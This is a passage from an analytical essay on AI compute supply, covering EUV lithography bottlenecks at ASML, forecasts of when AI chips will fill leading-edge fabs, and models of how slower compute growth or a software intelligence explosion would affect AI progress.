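Chip efficiency complicates the comparison because a gigawatt measures electricity, not computing. If a new chip did the same work as a Rubin with the same wafer area but half the electricity, the same wafers would fill half as many gigawatts of data centres. The limit would fall from 207 gigawatts to about 100, with no loss of computing power. If the new chip instead did twice the work with the same wafer area and electricity, the limit would stay at 207 gigawatts but represent twice as much computing. It is therefore safer to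 read Patel's result as the computing power of 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips, multiplied by any later gain in computing per wafer.

AI's share of the machines matters at least as much as any technical improvement. The 20 gigawatts that Patel expected in the United States in 2026 would need about 70 machines, roughly a quarter of those in use, if all the chips were Rubins. With half the machines in 2030, AI could still get about 100 gigawatts of new chips a year. This would be a large expansion, and the calculation does not depend on AI helping to build the machines.

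Patel's limit is well short of Greenblatt and Mallen's massive compute automation, which means more than ten times the trend. Ten times the American additions in 2026 would reach the limit, and the trend for 2030 is presumably higher than the 2026 level. A boom of that size this decade would need far faster machines, far more computing power per wafer, or a way to make chips without EUV.

### Why ASML can't simply double its output

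An EUV machine has to make light that air and glass absorb, shape it with mirrors, and place the resulting pattern on a wafer to within a few nanometres. ASML's suppliers build the main parts separately, and each part is difficult to make.

According to Patel, the light source drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses flatten the bead into the right shape, and the third makes it give off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the sources.

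The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light onto the wafer. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors, each with many extremely thin layers on a precisely curved surface. A flaw in any layer can spoil the image. At 60 machines a year, Zeiss needs to make only about 1,100 mirrors, so it works more like a craft workshop than a mass producer. Patel guesses that it has fewer than a thousand people making them, all highly specialised.

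The pattern is on a mask, which moves in one direction while the wafer moves in the other. Both accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, stop, and repeat the movement dozens of times for each wafer. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres. Several parts contribute to any misalignment, so each usually has to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

ASML depends on more than 10,000 suppliers, including its suppliers' own suppliers. A single missing component can delay final assembly, according to Jacobs in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, and ASML has trouble finding enough engineers in the Netherlands. Assembly takes months even before a machine reaches the customer's fab.

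Patel and ASML disagree about which of these problems matters most. Patel stresses the suppliers, who he thinks don't believe AI companies' forecasts and so plan for less than their customers will want. ASML says its suppliers, including Zeiss, don't limit its output. JPMorgan analysts who met Dassen in September likewise wrote that the limit was how fast ASML could assemble the machines, according to Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*.

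If ASML is right, it has more room to expand than Patel assumed. A machine that spends less time in the clean room frees space for the next one, and Fouquet says ASML can reach 110 machines a year by using its existing buildings better. To make more than that, it will probably need its new site near Eindhoven. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that the first phase is due in 2029, which leaves little time for it to affect the number of machines running in 2030.

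ASML has an interest in reassuring its shareholders, though, and its recent experience supports Patel's point about cautious planning. Most fabs also need immersion machines, an older type. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of these than customers turned out to want, so shipments were weak in early 2026 and ASML had to spend the rest of the year catching up.

### Ways round the limit

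The quickest way to increase EUV capacity is to speed up machines that fabs already own. ASML (2026) said in an interview about its July results that many of its upgrades are mostly software and need little downtime. Upgrades also avoid the long wait for a new machine and take up no extra clean-room space. Stronger light sources would shorten each exposure. Patel describes an increase from 500 to 1,000 watts, but Jacobs writes that the stronger sources will take years to deploy fully.

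Musk favours a more radical change, a free-electron laser, which makes light from a beam of fast-moving electrons. ASML sees no reason to try one, since its present lasers are still improving. ASML has a stake in the existing design, but any replacement would still need years of testing before a chipmaker trusted it with production.

Chipmakers could also use fewer EUV passes per wafer. One option is ASML's newer "high-NA" machine, which prints finer detail, so one exposure can replace two or three on a standard machine. Intel already uses it for some of its processors. But each machine costs about $400 million, and TSMC has called the technology too expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung plans to use it in volume for DRAM in 2028, while TSMC is waiting until 2030 or 2031. High-NA will therefore probably add little to the supply of AI logic chips before the end of the decade.

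Chipmakers could also go back to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the technology that came before EUV. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. By splitting a pattern over several exposures, called multi-patterning, they can print finer features than one exposure allows. Chinese companies make 7-nanometre chips this way. Extra exposures add cost and chances for error, and memory makers are moving layers from immersion to EUV because one EUV exposure is cheaper than several immersion ones. If EUV machines became scarce enough, memory makers could move some layers back.

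The supply of immersion machines is also limited. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026 and plans the same percentage increases as for EUV. Moving AI logic to 7-nanometre lines would considerably reduce performance and save only part of the EUV work. Logic accounts for about 60 per cent of the EUV passes in a gigawatt of Rubins, so even if AI chips needed no EUV for logic, the EUV passes needed for memory would limit the machines to supporting about two and a half times as many gigawatts.

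China could add capacity outside this limit. Export controls prevent its chipmakers from buying EUV machines, and Patel says all their 7- and 14-nanometre lines run on DUV machines from ASML. He is confident that China will be able to make DUV machines entirely by itself by 2030. He guesses that it will make about 100 a year, but admits that this figure is very uncertain. ASML makes several times that number today, and some Chinese toolmakers still buy parts from Japan.

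Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make it reliable and fast enough for a fab. China may go faster, since it knows that the technology works and has many engineers and plenty of money. If China took as long as ASML did, a machine that first worked in 2028 would reach mass production between 2033 and 2035. Chinese lithography therefore matters much more to forecasts that put transformative AI in the mid-2030s than to those that put it before 2030.

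A new Western competitor would face the same delay, and Patel knows of no company outside China that is close to matching ASML. In the meantime, companies with new ideas will mostly have to buy ASML's machines. ASML already sees Musk's Terafab as a potential customer, according to JPMorgan. At Patel's rates, making a million N3-type logic wafers a month would take about 400 EUV machines, and the accompanying memory would take another 300. The logic wafers alone would require more machines than ASML plans to make in 2026, 2027 and 2028 combined.

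## When compute growth would slow, and what that would do to AI progress

Growth in AI compute will probably slow before lithography machines run short. Once AI chips use all the leading-edge wafers that can be diverted from phones and PCs, their supply can grow only as fast as fab capacity. That could happen as early as 2027 or as late as 2031, depending on which fabs one counts. AI progress would slow some time later, and how much it slowed would depend on how closely capability follows compute.

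### When AI will have filled the fabs

Suppose AI uses a share s of all leading-edge wafers. If the number it uses grows by a factor w each year and total capacity grows by a factor c, AI's share grows by w ÷ c each year. It reaches 100 per cent after

years = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(w ÷ c)

Epoch AI initially estimated that AI used 12 per cent of N3 and N5 wafers in 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected fab capacity to grow about 15 per cent each year and the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold each year. At those rates, AI's share would grow 1.43-fold a year (1.65 ÷ 1.15) and reach 100 per cent in about six years. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year instead, this would take about four years.

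| AI's share of wafers | Years to 100% if AI's use grows 1.65-fold a year | Years to 100% if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of N3 and N5 (2025, first estimate) | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| 10% of N3 and N5 (2025, revised estimate) | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 35% of N3 and N5 (2026, rough combination) | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 60% of N3 alone (2026) | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Counting from the middle of each year, the first row gives a date of 2031 or 2029, while the last gives 2027 at either rate. At 1.43-fold annual growth, a share takes 4.5 years to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent. About one of those years is the time between the two estimates. Most of the rest comes from leaving out N5 and from counting server processors and network chips as well as AI chips.

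The assumed growth rates fit the available estimates fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that AI's share of the two families rose from 7 to 10 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which is also a factor of 1.43, although both shares are rounded. At that rate, a 60 per cent share of N3 in 2026 would grow to 86 per cent in 2027, matching the forecast by Chiam and colleagues.

Still, AI probably won't run out of wafers to take from other products as early as 2027. TSMC is adding N3 fabs and converting N5 tools, so N3 capacity may grow faster than 15 per cent a year. If it grows at 30 per cent, AI would take 2.1 years to fill N3 instead of 1.4. AI chips will also eventually move to N2, where their makers can bid against phone makers for more wafers. But TSMC wants to keep its other customers, so it may limit AI's share of N3. If the limit is 80 per cent, AI would reach it in less than a year at the original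 growth rates.

When AI reaches the limit, its use of wafers can grow only 1.15-fold a year. If performance per unit of area keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, as Dean assumes, growth in the computing power of new chips falls from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.55-fold.

AI used nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, yet compute growth did not slow, because manufacturers can convert ordinary memory lines and add packaging lines much faster than they can build fabs.

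### Forecasts of a slowdown, and what has happened since

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow tenfold, to 100 million H100 equivalents, by the end of 2027. He expected packaging and memory to limit production until then. Each would roughly double every year, but harder manufacturing would reduce the gain to 1.65-fold.

Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to be a constraint before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of N3 and N5 capacity in 2023, and TSMC had reportedly run some of those lines at 70 per cent of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 per cent of existing capacity by 2027. (Four doublings of 3 per cent actually give 48 per cent, or 27 per cent after allowing for new fabs.) After 2027 he expected wafers to become the limit and growth in chip production to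 fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2025 | 11 million H100e | About 13.3 million sold |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold |
| Growth of production in 2026 | 2.3-fold | About 2.5-fold a year |
| Leading-edge wafers | No constraint until after 2027 | N3 short by early 2026 |

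The outcomes come mostly from Epoch AI, whose count leaves out chips sold before 2022. That omission may explain why Dean's figure for the stock of chips at the end of 2024 is higher than Epoch AI's, and it makes the two growth rates hard to compare exactly. Even so, his forecast for the quantity of chips was good, though a little low.

Dean's forecast for wafers has been less accurate. He counted N3 and N5 capacity together, although he expected Rubin to use N3, and there is still room in the combined total. The N3 shortage came early because so many chip designers moved to N3 at about the same time. The early shortage is a reason to give more weight to the shorter times in the first table, at least for the newest chips.

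In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that recent growth in AI training compute has depended on rising budgets. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100s. By 2024 the largest training systems had about 100,000 H100s, and he expected one in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The Abilene system would have about 160 times the raw computing power of GPT-4's, which works out to 3.55-fold growth a year over four years. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest of the growth had to come from higher spending.

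Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest training system rises about 2.35-fold a year. It would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he considers just about possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more useful by then. If budgets stop growing, training systems will improve only as fast as computing power per dollar. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

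He adds that text would run short at around the same time. A model that used the whole 2028 system efficiently might need 1,400 trillion tokens. To reach that total, developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, and models learn less from each repetition.

Nesov's post uses the same growth factors as Dean, and a commenter thought them too pessimistic. He expected chip production to grow about 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov's calculation holds budgets flat for two decades. In the discussion that followed, he allowed for modest budget growth, which moves his projected date from 2050 to about 2045. Either way, the slowdown from the present pace is about threefold or more.

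Growth in the size of data centres has shown no sign of slowing so far. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. Developers' budgets are growing faster than he assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

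Nesov's forecast also depends on AI failing to become a huge commercial success, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But in June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding.

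In early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, for reasons that have little to do with chip supply. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Ord thought they could increase it roughly tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, in which a model learns from text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Spending on reinforcement learning could then grow only as fast as total training budgets. Letting a model think for longer also improves its answers, but makes each one more expensive.

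*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, argues that AI progress would remain very fast even if compute growth slowed. Better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and hardware improves 1.4-fold. Together, these gains are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every 1.6 years, without any increase in AI investment as a share of the economy. The reply treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute growth, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

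### How the stock grows after production slows

A slowdown in chip production takes time to affect the compute in use, because the stock of chips keeps growing even when production is flat. After a long period of production growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's output is 60 per cent of the stock at the end of that year, so even flat production would add another 60 per cent in the first year. Dean forecasts a milder slowdown, with chip production still growing 1.25-fold a year and performance still improving.

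| Years after the slowdown | No slowdown: 2.5-fold growth in new compute | Chip area grows 1.25-fold, performance 1.35-fold | Chip area flat, performance grows 1.35-fold | Both flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 39 | 11 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

The figures are multiples of the chip stock when the slowdown begins, assuming no chips are retired. If owners retired chips after five years, flat production could not raise the stock above five years' output, which is three times the starting level.

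With Dean's growth rates, the world would have about twice as much compute after one year and 11 times as much after four. Without the slowdown, it would have 2.5 times as much after one year and 39 times as much after four, so the slowdown would be hard to notice in the first year.

A slowdown in AI progress may come even later. Another commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and they can keep finding better algorithms with the compute they already have. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

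### METR's time horizon as a baseline

To estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI capability, many forecasters use the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

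The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with faster growth since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the recent doubling time at 89 days, but later readings suggest about four months, which is the better baseline now.

The trend is becoming hard to measure. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks cost more to create, and METR has to pay people to spend days on them.

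In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, points out other problems with METR's time horizons. The people whose work set the times for long tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the short ones. Because of how METR fits its curve, a model can improve at some tasks and still get a shorter measured horizon. He doubts these flaws matter much in practice, but it is also unclear how long a horizon AI would need to automate a real job.

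### If capability grows in proportion to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the trend to compute. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E. If researchers find new ideas harder to come by as algorithms improve, A eventually grows at a rate proportional to the growth of E. With training and experiments each taking a constant share of a developer's research compute, this gives

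growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

The growth rates are logarithmic. γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If all three are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

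In this model, a slowdown in compute growth therefore slows AI progress in two ways. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does the number of experiments that might have made training more efficient.

The evidence for a constant γ comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks and measured the rest less carefully than METR usually does. One common slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the groups of results, and 95 per cent after they corrected for some models' inefficient balance of size and training data. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

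The fit is good, but it rests on only two families and 30 data points. The returns also seem to decline slightly for the largest models. If they do, a compute slowdown would cause longer delays than in the main forecast.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. Under these projections, OpenAI's compute grows close to its past trend until about 2028, then more slowly. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people a month would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. An AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on such tasks would arrive seven years later than on the past trend.

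The delay is longer for the harder milestone because less of the progress towards it happens before 2028. By the same logic, a slowdown that begins after an AI reaches some threshold can't delay its reaching that threshold.

These dates now look too late, because the forecast assumed that horizons would double every seven months. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, by METR's later measurements. At that rate, horizons would have reached about 7 hours by March 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours for a model it evaluated that month. In a version with declining returns, Whitfill and colleagues found a seven-year delay even for a one-week horizon. That result is hard to believe, because a working week is only about 1.3 doublings away from 16 hours.

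The proportional rule can still be useful with newer numbers. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and assumes compute growth slows immediately. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Yearly growth in the developer's compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to one month | Time to one year |
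|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 months | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.7-fold | 10.5 months | 3.0 years | 6.1 years |
| 1.4-fold | 16.5 months | 4.6 years | 9.6 years |

The second row assumes that the developer can no longer increase its share of the world's compute, while world compute keeps growing at the present rate. The third is close to Dean's rate for new chips after 2027, and the fourth is Nesov's rate with flat budgets. Since the slowdown has not started yet, the actual delays would be shorter than the table implies, particularly for a one-month horizon.

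The proportional rule doesn't fully explain the recent acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. The time horizon was doubling every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If research compute then grew about fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute has recently, the rule would predict a doubling time of about six months. The observed doubling time is about four months, so something other than total compute also sped up progress.

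Kokotajlo thinks the most likely cause is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. In December 2025 he expected the trend to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of the compute used for training. Ord makes a similar argument. If Kokotajlo is right, the four-month doubling time includes a temporary gain, and the horizon could begin to grow more slowly even if growth in chip supply did not slow.

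Whitfill and colleagues also leave human researchers out of their model, but this makes little difference. When they add the growth of OpenAI's staff, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Their omission of AI that does research itself matters more. They assume that compute for experiments always limits progress, which rules out a software feedback loop.

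### Giving training a larger share

Frontier training runs could keep growing at the same pace for a while after growth in a developer's total compute slows. Denain and Wu argue in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final run that produces a new model uses only a minority of research compute. Developers use most of the rest to run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. They could move some of that compute into the final run.

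Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a developer's total research compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, it could maintain that pace by doubling the share used for the final training run every year. Starting from a tenth, the share Whitfill and colleagues use in one of their calculations, the final run would take half of research compute after 2.3 years. If the total grew 1.7-fold a year, maintaining the same pace would bring the share to half in a year and a half.

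Moving compute in this way would keep the slowdown from showing in statistics on training runs, but it would raise capability much less than training compute. With Whitfill and colleagues' value of γ, five times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.1 times as long. The developer also loses almost half of its experiments, which reduces algorithmic progress. Using their estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, this loss eventually reduces the gain to about 1.6 times, or less than three months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

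The gain could be larger if reinforcement learning benefits more from extra compute than the Llama and Qwen models did. A developer could also take compute away from serving customers, which would reduce its revenue. But both shares have an upper limit, so raising them can postpone a slowdown in training compute growth by a few years at most.

### Compute in the AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the forecasters behind AI 2027, accounts for AI speeding up research. One of its main milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI developer's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will arrive by extending METR's trend, plotted against effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) instead of dates.

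The model divides a developer's compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders, so slower compute growth affects all three. Coders and experiment compute also depend on each other. When compute is scarce, adding AI coders helps less and less because they have too little compute to test their code. Extra experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with a tenfold increase counting as only about a 4.5-fold increase.

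In December 2025 the forecasters lowered their projections for how fast the leading developer's compute and staff would grow. This delayed their median date for a closely related milestone, the superhuman coder, by about one year. Including experiment compute, which their earlier model had left out, added roughly another year. The forecast's total delay compared with that model was five years.

A delay of one year is much shorter than the four or seven years that Whitfill and colleagues found, though the two results measure different things. In most runs of the AI Futures model, better software contributes more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence. The main version also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, so the trend eventually rises steeply even if compute grows more slowly.

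This assumption about the trend has a larger effect than the change in compute and staff. With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029. With a steady exponential trend instead of an accelerating one, it arrives in 2034, or in 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months. His own median at the time was 2030, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2032. Lifland had pushed the model's date back by more than a year, partly because he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

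Slower compute growth can also lengthen the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. A reader found that making each doubling of the horizon slightly harder delayed the Automated Coder and increased this gap from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the model's developers thought the gap grew mainly because compute would be growing more slowly by then, leaving AI researchers with less new hardware for their experiments.

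## Whether better software on existing chips could be enough

A slowdown in chip supply would matter much less if a software feedback loop let AI keep improving its own algorithms on the same chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, argues that this loop will probably start before any similar loop in chip design or production. Software research needs no physical work, and developers can collect training data from their own staff. Training a new frontier model also takes only about three months, much less time than building a new fab.

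A weak feedback loop already exists, because AI helps developers write the code used to build better AI. For existing chips to be enough, this loop may have to be so strong that progress keeps speeding up even when developers add no chips or people. Researchers call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

### When the loop sustains itself

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. The standard model of this trade-off, which economists developed for research in general, is

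yearly growth rate of software efficiency = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency and R is research effort. λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and equals 1 if they never duplicate each other's work. β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ ÷ β is the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

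The table shows how long software would take to become about a thousand times more efficient (ten doublings), assuming the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1.

| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
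| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 15 months |

Forethought's central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is consistent with every row of the table. Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software range from 0.8 to 3.5. Forethought estimates about a 50 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

Forethought also estimates how far software could improve before reaching physical limits. It assumes that training the first AI as capable as top human experts will take about 10²⁹ operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore make training 100,000 times more efficient, and Forethought guesses that software could then improve by another factor of ten million. The total, a factor of a trillion, would be worth about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The guess is very uncertain, and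 Forethought also describes a scenario in which the loop stalls after about a thousandfold gain.

The formula above treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

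Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress accelerates only if the return to research is above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

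Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizon to estimate a return of 3.45 for capability, and estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that vary all the inputs, software sets off an explosion 49 per cent of the time. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where that rate is slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it is fastest. Published estimates of the rate differ by about a factor of ten.

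The result is close to Forethought's 50 per cent, but the two are not independent, because both rely on the same small literature on algorithmic progress. Tadepalli's model also includes only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the chips those researchers would need for experiments.

### Why a shortage of experiments could stop it

AI researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before would soon have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

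How much this matters depends on whether extra thought, which takes labour, can replace experiments, which take compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Labour and compute replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1. If σ is 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

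The usual formula for the speed of research is

speed = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ), with σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. Both inputs start at 1. If ρ is negative, which means σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the speed of software progress cannot exceed α^(1 ÷ ρ). The table gives this speed relative to today's when compute stays fixed and both weights are one half.

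| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.71, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only 5.7. That speedup would still be dramatic, but it would not last, because research effort stops growing once it reaches its ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find. With β at 0.83, which corresponds to the return of 1.2 in the first table, each doubling of efficiency would then take 1.8 times as long as the one before.

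The value of 0.71 comes from a study of American manufacturing, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. Epoch AI used that number to argue that a software explosion might stop before efficiency improved tenfold.

The ceiling also depends on α, the weight given to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute's weight is therefore two-thirds instead of one half, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at 0.83.

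Even an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of exactly 1, which sets no ceiling, can be too low for the loop to sustain itself. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the growth in research effort when both inputs grow together, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only about 26 per cent. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), this cuts the return to research about threefold, to below 1.

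### Conflicting estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of the elasticity for frontier AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

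Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58. When chips got cheaper, developers bought so many more that they spent a larger share of their research budgets on chips, as one would expect if compute could readily replace people. On this estimate there is no ceiling, and a software explosion is plausible if the return to research is high enough.

But a chip that could run a frontier-scale experiment in 2016 could run only a tiny fraction of one in 2024, because frontier models had become so much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion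 would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu think is unlikely.

The data aren't good enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to count all staff as researchers and guess which chips each company used.

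The first estimate is also less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the second figure falls below 1 and so implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times today's speed, high enough to make little difference at the start of an explosion.

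### Forethought's case for a high ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the compute bottleneck. Most of the manufacturing studies cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two. A software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many powers of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Economists also find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whichever input has become cheap. AI systems that do research and think quickly might reorganise their work in weeks.

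The studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could be smarter and faster as well. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models.

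More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, a developer can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. This helps only if small experiments remain informative as the best models improve. Forethought points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, which reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments.

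That is good evidence against the most extreme view, that progress depends entirely on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that developers could do without more compute, because their total compute for experiments grew rapidly throughout the decade. The number of researchers also grew, and either increase could have made up for the shortage of large experiments.

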